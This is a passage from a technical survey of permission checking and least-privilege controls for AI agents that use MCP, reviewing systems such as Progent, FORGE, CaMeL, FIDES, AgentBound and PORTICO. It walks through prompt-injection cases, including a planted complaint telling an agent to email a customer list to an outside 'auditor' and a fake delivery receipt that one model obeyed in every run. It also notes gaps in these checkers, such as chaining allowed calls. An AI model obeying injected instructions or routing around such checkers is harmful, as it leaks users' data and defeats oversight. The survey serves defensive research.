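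The ordinary rules are still written for cases where a person can give consent in a browser. The November roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges this and notes that servers often rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens instead. The maintainers plan to standardize how agents use their own identity or a user's, and the roadmap says sub-agents need narrower authority than the agent that started them. These are priorities for the coming months, and the maintainers may change or postpone them.

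### How many servers implement authorization

The best measurement comes from Zhou and colleagues in May 2026. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then sent each one an MCP greeting. Of these, 7,973 replied as working servers. A manual check of 100 of them found one that wasn't an MCP server.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
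| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

These figures cover only servers that anyone on the internet can reach, and each server counts equally, however much it is used. In a random sample of the servers without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers.

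Other surveys also found many open servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth, although some of those used fixed tokens or API keys. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* examined exposed servers in cloud environments and found that about 42 percent returned real data to an anonymous caller. Such a server typically uses its own stored login for the system behind it, so anyone who reaches the server gets that login's access. Wiz sells cloud security, but its advice to limit what those logins can access doesn't require buying anything.

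It is harder to tell how many servers use the newer rules. Wiz found that nearly all the exposed servers it found used the original 2024 version. In April, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found that 89.4 percent of 12,520 services used the March 2025 version and only 0.7 percent used the November version. The difference may come partly from which version each scanner requested, because under the older versions a server replies with the requested version if it supports it. Neither survey covers the July version.

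A server that uses OAuth can still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw and found at least one in every server. The most common problems involved dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself automatically. Some servers let anyone register a client with any return address. An attacker could register a client with their own address, persuade a user to approve it and receive the authorization code. The July version of the protocol deprecated dynamic client registration but kept it for compatibility.

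OAuth flaws are probably less common overall than among the 119 servers tested. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers with dynamic registration, and had to leave out 316 because strict company access controls prevented testing. None of the nine flaws concerns excessive scopes, so the study can't show how many servers follow the advice to keep scopes minimal.

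## Rules checked on every tool call

The permission table limits the reporting assistant to ten customers' complaints from one quarter, but a token with the scope `complaints:read` doesn't enforce that limit. An ordinary program, called a checker, can enforce it by comparing each tool call with rules someone wrote beforehand and refusing any call they don't allow. The model takes no part in the decision, so an injected instruction can change which calls the model writes but can't make the checker allow a forbidden one.

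Researchers' proposals differ mainly in what a rule can refer to. Some rules can refer only to a tool's name and arguments, while others can also refer to where the data in a call came from.

### Rules over tool names and arguments

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) build each rule from an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on its arguments, and a fallback for refused calls. The conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match text against a pattern. The fallback can stop the agent, hand the decision to the user, or return an error message so the agent can continue another way.

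When the model writes a call, Progent does the following:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the forbid rules and refuses the call if any of them matches.
3. It tests the allow rules and lets the call through unchanged if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it refuses the call.

A company can also rank several policies by priority. Progent checks a lower policy only if the higher ones neither allow nor forbid the call, so a lower policy can't override either decision. For example, if the company-wide policy allows `read_file` everywhere, a policy for one task can't restrict it to one folder. Company-wide policies should therefore mostly forbid calls.

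Progent sits between the agent and its tools. A developer can add it to the agent as a library, or a user can route an existing agent's tool calls through a proxy. The proxy requires no changes to the agent's code, but it misses any built-in tools that don't go through MCP, which for a coding agent may include the command line. People write the fixed rules, and a language model can add more based on the user's request.

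With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks. In this test, people wrote only a general policy that allowed harmless read-only tools, and a model wrote the remaining rules. To imitate a careless user, the researchers approved every extra permission the model proposed. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the success rate of attacks fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero, but the people who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

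Argument rules also need tools whose arguments show what a call will do. A browser agent that clicks at screen coordinates gives a checker almost nothing to test. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that avoids this problem by applying its rules to the web requests the clicks produce.

### A policy for the reporting assistant

In a slightly simplified version of Progent's notation, the assistant's policy could look like this:

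```
forbid send_email           when { true }, fallback return "This task does not use email."
allow  get_revenue_file     when { true }
allow  get_report_template  when { true }
allow  search_complaints    when { customer in TOP_TEN and quarter == "2026-Q3" }
allow  get_customer         when { customer in TOP_TEN }
allow  save_report          when { not (text match "https?://|<img") }
allow  notify_manager       when { true }
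```

`TOP_TEN` holds the ten names that a program copied from the revenue file. The pattern for `save_report` catches ordinary web links and images but not every form, so the tool should also strip links itself. The policy omits two limits from the permission table because a condition can refer only to the arguments of the current call. The host has to enforce these limits by withdrawing the policy after two hours and making sure the manager gets only one notification.

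The rule forbidding `send_email` is redundant for now, since the policy blocks any tool it doesn't mention. But if someone later adds a rule that allows email, the forbid rule will still take precedence until someone removes it.

Suppose one of Northfield Foods' complaints contains a planted instruction to email the customer list to an outside "auditor":

1. The model calls `search_complaints` for Northfield Foods and the third quarter. The call matches an allow rule, and the server returns the complaints, including the planted one.
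2. The model follows the instruction and writes a call to `send_email`, even though the tool isn't on its list.
3. The host passes the call to the checker before any MCP client receives it. The forbid rule matches, so the checker refuses the call.
4. The model receives the error message and goes back to the report.
5. The checker records the refusal:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:52:17Z",
  "task": "complaints-2026-Q3",
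  "agent": "report-assistant",
  "on_behalf_of": "sales-manager",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "recipient": "auditor@example.net",
  "decision": "refused",
  "rule": "forbid send_email",
  "policy_version": 12,
  "last_result_read": "search_complaints: Northfield Foods"
}
```

The entry leaves out the body of the email so that the log doesn't hold another copy of the customer list. An investigator can use the last field to see where to look for the planted text. The entry includes the policy version because the rules may have changed by the time anyone reads the log.

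### Rules that use the history of a call

The email call was easy to refuse because the task didn't require email. If the manager later asks the assistant to answer the complaints, the policy has to allow `send_email` to the ten customers' addresses. A rule that checks only the recipient would then allow a reply to Northfield Foods even if it contained a competitor's order history.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules that can. Their system, FORGE, appears to be a later version of PCAS, the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. Its policies are in Datalog, a language for database queries in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. A rule for the replies could look like this:

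```
Uses(e, c) :- RecordOf(e, c).
Uses(e, c) :- DependsOn(e, f), Uses(f, c).
Deny(a)    :- EmailTo(a, x), Uses(a, y), x != y.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event uses customer c's data if it returned c's record (first line) or if it depends on another event that used c's data, however many steps back (second line). The last line blocks an email to one customer if the email uses another customer's data.

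To find these dependencies, FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. FORGE can't determine which parts of the context a model used, so it links the model's output to the entire context. As a result, if the assistant has read all ten customers' records in one session, the rule above blocks every reply. This is another reason to give each customer a separate session.

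FORGE refuses an action if any rule derives `Deny`, and otherwise allows it if a rule derives `Allow`. If no rule derives either, it applies a default chosen by whoever deployed it, which should be refusal. The checks run in wrappers around the functions that run tools and around two common libraries for web requests, so agent code that opens a raw network connection bypasses them.

Users can write the Datalog rules themselves or have a language model translate them from ordinary language. The translation may drop a condition, so Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement has a rule and that the model added no extra rules.

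In one test of FORGE, a document contained instructions for a GPT-4.1-mini agent to send top-secret files to an outside address. When only its prompt forbade this, the agent sent the files in all five trials. FORGE blocked the leak in all five, and the agent still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials of one attack is a small sample, but the customer-service tests were much larger, with 164 airline and retail tasks, three models and four runs per task. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent for airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent for retail tasks. Most of the airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE had refused an action, such as a cancellation the airline's rules didn't permit. FORGE explained the refusal, which gave the agent a chance to correct itself. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites an earlier result in which PCAS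 raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 percent.

### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models so that the one choosing the actions never reads untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, such as a name or a summary, the interpreter gives the document to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable without showing it to the privileged model.

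For the complaints report, the program would search each customer's complaints, have the quarantined model summarize them and save the result. The planted instruction to send an email could reach only the quarantined model, which can't send one.

This division alone doesn't protect the data. If the program looks up an address in a document and then sends a file to it, an attacker who edits the document can redirect the file without changing the program. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that a programmer has to write. The policy examines the tool, its arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

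*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also finds that CaMeL is much more secure than simpler defenses, at a "comparatively modest utility cost".

Because CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, a long job may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that needs approval to disconnect a computer. If its program never requests approval, the agent does the whole investigation before CaMeL blocks the disconnection. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it starts and can return a faulty one to the model for repair. It can also enforce requirements about the whole job, such as closing every incident ticket the agent opens. But it simplifies loops to check them, so it may reject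 some safe programs.

FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar records but lets the planning model keep choosing actions as results come in. It gives every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if the manager and the finance team may read one file, and the manager and the sales team may read another, only the manager may read a summary of both.

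FIDES checks these labels just before a tool runs, using two main policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data influenced neither the choice of action nor its arguments.
- The agent may send data only to people whom its label lists as readers.

The first policy would soon block an ordinary agent, because its whole context becomes untrusted once it reads a complaint. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. A quarantined model can summarize the contents into another variable, which the planner passes to `save_report` without reading it. The company would have to relax the first policy for the report's text, since the complaints in it come from outsiders.

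Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted data. If a user asks it to schedule any meeting requested by email, its next step depends on whether an email contains a request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, which limits how much a planted instruction can influence the planner.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injected tasks, while FIDES with its policies carried out none. The checks made both kinds of agent less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

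| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking tasks failed by design. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment, which the first policy forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, so it may reduce task completion less with newer models.

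The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no such list of attacks, so it would have to decide for itself whether an outsider could edit, say, the account manager's name in a customer record.

Palumbo and colleagues ran the FIDES policy and a looser one of their own on AgentDojo. The looser policy asks whether the user requested an action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so the agent can sometimes act after reading untrusted text. In all four setups below, the agent was GPT-4o and saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. The figures are percentages:

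| Added defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 |
| Model picks the tools at the start | 3.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| FIDES policy | 0.6 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| Looser policy | 0.9 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, because it applied the FIDES policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which doesn't hide untrusted results in variables. But the two policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, so the comparison does show how much the exact rule affects the useful work an agent can do. The benchmark also counted some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked every harmful call the agent attempted. Without those, the attack success rates fall to 0.3 percent for the FIDES policy and 0.2 percent for the looser one. The remaining attacks affected only the agent's final answer, which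 FORGE didn't check.

### Declared permissions for MCP servers

Checking the model's tool calls can't control what a server does after it accepts a call. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Google Maps server with hidden code that sends its requests to an attacker's address. Both the model's call and the tool's description look normal.

AgentBound therefore restricts the server, in much the same way that a phone restricts an app. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs. For a server that reads and writes files, it could be:

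```json
{
  "description": "Reads templates and saves reports",
  "permissions": ["mcp.ac.filesystem.read", "mcp.ac.filesystem.write"]
}
```

Other entries cover network connections, running commands, the camera, the clipboard and so on. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows each entry to particular folders or web addresses. AgentBound then runs the unmodified server in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, with access to only the approved folders and addresses. But the container installs the server's software before it restricts the network, so a malicious installation script might still send data out.

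Limiting which folders a server can read and which addresses it can contact matters more than the manifest. Of the 296 popular servers examined, 83 percent needed outgoing network access and 74 percent needed to read files. Without those limits, a server with both permissions could leak any file on the machine.

Bühler and colleagues want each server's developer to maintain its manifest, with a language model writing the first draft. They sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters never replied. Of the 21 drafts that received a final verdict, developers accepted 17, the basis for the paper's 80.9 percent accuracy figure. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the model's manifests matched 28 of these exactly. Most of the differences were permissions the model had left out, which would make a server fail rather than give it too much access.

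Bühler and colleagues then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks from eight servers, missed those from five, and could stop only some of the attacks from the last. One of the five was a time server with an instruction in its description for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. AgentBound missed this attack because the transfer used a connection that the other server was allowed to make. AgentBound added less than a millisecond to a typical operation, but the researchers didn't measure whether agents completed as many tasks with it as without it.

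A company could use AgentBound together with Progent. AgentBound would run the assistant's file server in a container that can open only the revenue file, the template and the drafts folder, and Progent would check the text of each report.

### Permitted calls with a harmful purpose

After the checker refuses the email, the planted complaint can still corrupt the report, for example with an instruction to leave out every complaint about a faulty freezer. The policy would allow the resulting call to `save_report`.

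Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent such attacks. Their example is a seller who tricks a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product when the user would have accepted any of several. FIDES has the same weakness, since an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Allowing only trusted text in the report would prevent this, but then the assistant couldn't summarize complaints.

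Tracking where data came from helps more when the harm depends on a specific argument in the tool call. If a payment's account number must come from the company's supplier list, an attacker can't substitute another one by editing an invoice, though the agent might still pay a fraudulent invoice from a real supplier.

Rules that fit an agent's plan exactly can also allow too much. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that an agent could write a report by processing records on the company's own machines or by sending them to an outside analysis service. A policy tailored to the second plan would allow only the calls in that plan, but those calls would disclose the records, which the task doesn't require. They propose that, before the agent chooses a plan, the user's grant should list permitted effects, such as which data may go to whom and how much money the agent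 may spend. The permission table for the complaints report already does this, since it was written from the task and has no entry for an outside service.

### Rules that nobody maintains

All these guarantees depend on the policy being correct. FORGE enforces any rule it is given, including a bad one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent, because people easily make mistakes when writing policies by hand.

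Even correct rules go out of date. In January, the condition `quarter == "2026-Q3"` will block the next report. Somebody will complain when the assistant stops working, and a hurried administrator may replace the condition with `true`. An outdated policy may go unnoticed if it allows every call except those on a forbidden list. For example, a rule against `send_email` won't cover a second email tool named `send_message` that the company adds later.

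A tool can also change while its name and arguments stay the same. If a new version of `save_report` also shares the file with the whole sales team, the old rule allows that too. Wei and Xiong recommend rechecking a tool's effects whenever its version changes.

Software can do part of this maintenance. It can search a Datalog policy for contradictory and redundant rules before anyone uses the policy, and Progent can compare two versions of a policy to check whether the new one allows any call that the old one blocked. Neither check can determine whether the company still wants a rule. Most of the developers who received AgentBound's drafts didn't reply, which suggests that server makers can't be relied on to keep manifests current, so the company that runs a server should make one of its own employees responsible for the rules.

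### Small calls that add up

If a rule lets an agent call `get_customer` for one customer at a time, the agent can still copy the whole customer list by making 5,000 calls. Surapani and colleagues call limits on totals across calls "aggregation bounds". In their review, they list these bounds and enforcement while the agent runs as the two main unsolved problems.

Progent's rules can't impose such a limit, because they examine only the current call. If a rule allows purchases of up to m dollars, n purchases can cost n × m. To keep the total below a budget B, the checker has to store the amount already spent, S, and allow a new purchase of a dollars only if:

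S + a ≤ B

FORGE tracks earlier calls, but its policy language, Datalog, has no built-in support for time. To limit emails per hour, whoever writes the policy would have to handle the timestamps by hand. CaMeLoT can't set a budget for a loop in advance because its simplified loops don't record how many times they run.

The total must also cover every agent working on the task. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase and so make two between them. Even with a shared total, agents can overspend if they buy at the same time. Suppose two sub-agents share a 500-dollar limit and each tries to spend 300 dollars. If both read the total before either updates it, both purchases go through and the company spends 600 dollars.

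Wei and Xiong's remedy is an atomic reservation, in which the checker tests the budget and sets the money aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first sub-agent reserves 300 dollars, which leaves only 200, so the checker refuses the second sub-agent's request. If the first purchase fails, the checker can release the money. If the shop's reply never arrives, the checker should keep the money reserved until someone finds out whether the purchase went through. Wei and Xiong prove that reservations keep spending within the limit if the step is atomic, but they haven't yet tested their model in operation.

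A counter has to last for the whole period its limit covers. If it resets with every task, an agent can exceed a weekly limit by starting new tasks. The service that holds the data or money is often the best place to keep the counter, since every agent and session must go through it.

For the complaints report, the company can mostly avoid counting calls. The rule for `search_complaints` allows only complaints from ten customers in one quarter, so an agent can't retrieve any others, however many calls it makes. Fixing the set of records in advance is simpler than counting calls and works equally well with one agent or twenty.

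Information is harder to limit than money or records. In FIDES, one yes-or-no answer gives an attacker little influence over the planner, but 20 answers about the same document can distinguish more than a million cases. Each answer passes the check, and the policies that Costa and colleagues tested don't count the answers.

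## Permissions set per task and withdrawn afterwards

The reporting assistant's policy covers one report for one quarter. If the manager then asks for a price list, somebody has to write another policy, which is impractical for an assistant that gets dozens of different requests a day. Some research systems therefore work out the permissions from the request itself. Others focus on withdrawing permissions, because an attacker can still use a permission after the agent has finished with it.

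### Working out permissions from the request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The model gets the request, the tools' documentation and some context that the developer trusts, such as known email addresses and file names. It doesn't get the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could plant instructions. An ordinary program then enforces the policy.

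In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's address, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email. Each rule comes with a reason in plain language so that a person can check it.

An agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 12.0 of 20 file and email tasks with Conseca and 14.0 with no policy. With a fixed policy that blocked every change, it completed none. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

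Conseca's policy writer can't see email contents, so it can't determine which actions to allow if the manager tells the agent to do whatever a certain email asks. Conseca also checks each call separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* argues that a hijacked agent could predict which calls will pass and combine several harmless-looking ones into an attack.

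PAuth moves the check to the services that receive the calls, and it checks exact values. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, explain it with a payment between two banks:

1. The user signs a request to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. Both banks receive the text.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a short program. Ordinary code extracts the one call that Chase should expect, which is a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four.
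3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed record called an envelope.
4. Chase checks Citi's signature, does the arithmetic and accepts a transfer of 300 dollars. If the agent tries to send 301 dollars, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user first.

No OAuth scope could express this limit, because nobody knows the amount until Citi replies. Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks whose wording included every necessary detail. It authorized all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls that departed from them. With the tasks' original wording, it authorized only 71 without asking the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to something the services couldn't look up, such as instructions in a file.

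The attacks in this test changed an amount, used a different tool or skipped a condition, but none altered the request itself. PAuth's guarantee depends on each service's model translating the request correctly and on the user reading every request carefully before signing it. Each service also has to see the full request, including parts that concern other services.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan and look for the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers it. The search is harder than it sounds, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 functions accept more than one scope. MiniScope solves this problem:

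minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), with every planned call covered by a chosen scope

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of functions that v permits. The user then approves the chosen scopes for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope discards the session's permissions when the session ends.

If an injected instruction adds a deletion to the plan, the user gets a request for a broader scope and can refuse it. But MiniScope doesn't stop misuse within an approved scope, such as an email to the wrong person. Its default cost is also a crude measure of risk, since a scope that permits one kind of deletion gets a lower cost than one that permits five kinds of reading. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. If two sets have the same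 cost, the solver may return the one that the user would consider more dangerous.

### A classifier tested on 600 tasks

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a simpler design for companies. It ignores exact values and predicts only which of 15 permissions a task needs, such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. An agent gets a permission only if it passes three layers:

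- The role ceiling lists everything that agents in a given department may ever have.
- The classifier, a small language model trained to sort text, reads the task description and predicts the permissions it needs.
- The prohibition rules break up dangerous pairs. For example, an agent that can read the database loses the ability to make web requests, unless company policy allows its department to combine the two.

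The data come from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which has 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the fewest permissions it needs. A language model generated the tasks and labels, and an independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The classifier has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

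The classifier gives each permission a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the recommended configuration, the minimum score for granting a permission is 0.8 if it is high-risk, 0.6 if medium-risk and 0.4 if low-risk.

To measure exposure, Noyan gives each high-risk permission a weight of 3, each medium-risk one 2 and each low-risk one 1. There are four, eight and three of these respectively, so an agent with all 15 permissions has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31. The table shows how much of this each combination of layers removed on the 100 held-out tasks:

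| Layers in use | Average exposure removed, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

The share of exposure removed overstates the benefit because it counts every lost permission as a gain, including those the task needed. An agent with no permissions would score 100 percent. The starting point is also unusually permissive, since a careful company would already have role ceilings. Measured against those ceilings, the classifier still removed 78.3 percent of the remaining exposure, so setting permissions by task removes much more than setting them by department alone.

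The last column shows the main obstacle to using the system. Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for letting it block permissions in a real company. Fewer than 10 percent of tasks could lose a permission they needed, and the classifier had to reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that, averaged over the permissions, at least 90 percent of its grants were correct. No configuration met both. With the ceiling and the classifier, nearly a quarter of the tasks would fail or have to wait for somebody to grant more access.

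Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model given six examples in its prompt, withheld a needed permission in 11 percent of tasks at one setting, compared with 21 percent for the small classifier, but left nearly twice as much unneeded exposure. At its loosest setting, Haiku reduced these failures to 10 percent, which still narrowly missed the limit, and left more than four times as much unneeded exposure as the small classifier.

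Noyan blames much of the remaining error on the list of permissions. A single permission to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive records, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. This permission accounted for a quarter of unneeded grants, and Noyan proposes splitting it by sensitivity. In another trial, when a fixed list determined whether agents could send email outside the company, the share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21 to 18 percent. The remaining losses were spread almost evenly across the other permissions, so no single fix would bring the rate below 10 percent. Until the rate is that low, a company could have the classifier log the permissions it would have withheld, without blocking any.

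The prohibition rules added nothing because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then switched the classifier off to test whether the rules would limit exposure without it. They removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the exposure in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. The role ceilings included both permissions in a forbidden pair, so the rules removed one of them even when it was the only one of the two that a task needed. Noyan recommends applying the rules when an agent tries to use the second permission in a pair, but hasn't tested this.

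### Poisoned task descriptions

All 600 of Noyan's tasks are legitimate, so the 84.4 percent is weak evidence of how the system would perform under attack. The classifier can't identify who wrote each part of a task description. Suppose the sales manager pastes in a customer's email that asks for every customer's order history to be sent to an outside auditor, and adds "please deal with this". Sending the histories would require access to the database and to outside email, so an accurate classifier would grant both, and improving its accuracy would make this mistake more likely.

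The role ceiling stops the attack only if the manager's department never has those permissions. Noyan's rule against combining those permissions exempts four of the six departments, because their ordinary work requires both. Surapani and colleagues similarly object that, in PAuth, a manipulated request can lead a service to expect a broader call than the user intended. The user would have to notice the change before signing.

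It helps to set the permissions before the agent reads anything from outside. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. In the tests reported in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), researchers supplied each task's permitted actions and resources, and the model could not add to them. Setting permissions by hand also protects against text pasted into the request, but a company would need somebody to review each kind of task. It would take less work for the host to keep pasted text separate and give the classifier only the manager's own words, but the classifier would then miss any permission that only the pasted text made necessary.

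The people who set limits at the start also can't predict what the agent will discover. A coding agent may trace a failing build to a file that nobody mentioned, and then need permission to open it.

### How unused permissions build up

If an agent turns out to need more permissions during a task, the simplest approach is to add them and leave them in place until the task ends. MCP scopes tend to grow this way. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the result by counting the permissions that the agent has at each step but doesn't need for that step.

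Their method is easy to apply to a simplified complaints report with three steps: search, save and notify. The table lists the permissions available at each step under three arrangements:

| Step | All granted at the start | Added when needed | Only the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search, save, notify | Search | Search |
| Save | Search, save, notify | Search, save | Save |
| Notify | Search, save, notify | Search, save, notify | Notify |
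| Total unneeded | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |

Adding permissions gradually halves the total because the agent no longer receives permissions before it needs them, but the agent still keeps those it has finished using. In the first two arrangements, the assistant can still search while it saves the report, and can still search and save while it sends the notification.

Yu and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen2 7B, in a simulated email task. The model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After sending the reply, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 runs that included the attack. It succeeded in all nine runs where its permission to send lasted for the rest of the task. In the other three, the permission ended with the first message,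 so the second was blocked, and the model went on to archive the original.

The experiment tested one old model in one scenario, and the three repetitions of each arrangement gave identical results. The researchers also specified exactly which permission each step needed. A real system has to determine that, and it needs a reliable sign that a step is over.

### Closing a permission when its job is done

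*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. It uses events that the model can't fake to tell when a step is over. Somebody first writes a contract for the task, listing the files the agent may use from the start, the extra files it may request, the events that end each extra permission and the things it may never do.

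In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file, `src/api.py`, and carry it over to a second, `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. It asks for the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates a handle, which is a reference that works only for that file, for the permitted actions and for as long as the permission lasts.
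3. The agent reads and edits the second file through the handle.
4. PORTICO runs the tests and they pass. It cancels the handle and removes it from the tools it offers the model.
5. If the agent tries to use the old handle, PORTICO refuses. To get a new one, the agent needs a fresh event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval.

If the agent requests an unrelated file of packaging notes, PORTICO denies the request at every stage because the contract doesn't allow it. The model also can't extend or end a permission by reporting that a subtask is complete. Only an event from the test program, the workflow software or an authorized person can do that.

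Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In one test, both versions completed all 10 runs, and the agent then tried to reread a file it no longer needed. PORTICO refused all 10 attempts, and the other version allowed all 10. In a second test, scripts tried to write to files through expired handles. PORTICO blocked all six writes, and the other version carried out all six. The results were the same for changes to the code's history and for network requests.

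These tests mainly confirm that the software cancels permissions as designed. They don't measure how often a real attacker would exploit an old permission. A third version let the model see a broad range of requests but refused expired handles in the same way, and it also blocked every late action in the live tests. Refusing the call therefore provided the protection, and hiding the option from the model wasn't necessary.

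Withdrawing permissions also made agents less useful. In the main set of coding tasks, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of allowed tools. On tasks from real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs across several models with PORTICO, and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no way to restore it, and some models never requested it again. Refusing all extra permissions was much worse than granting them, and cut the success rate on the main coding tasks to 21 percent.

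Someone has to write each contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long this takes. For a routine job such as the complaints report, the same contract could work every quarter. The host can count the searches, so it could withdraw `search_complaints` after the tenth customer's results arrive. It could withdraw `save_report` once the file is saved. If a search fails, the host should keep `search_complaints` available until a retry succeeds.

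### Leases and a privilege budget

PORTICO needs a contract that specifies when each permission should end. A lease is simpler because it expires after a set time. Parkinson and colleagues combine leases with a budget in an October proposal called elastic least privilege. Nobody has tested it on a working agent, and the numbers in its example come from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the mechanism easy to follow.

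The example concerns a coding agent whose owner has two public repositories to work on and 48 private ones:

| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sets what the agent always has, at no cost | Read issues in the two public repositories |
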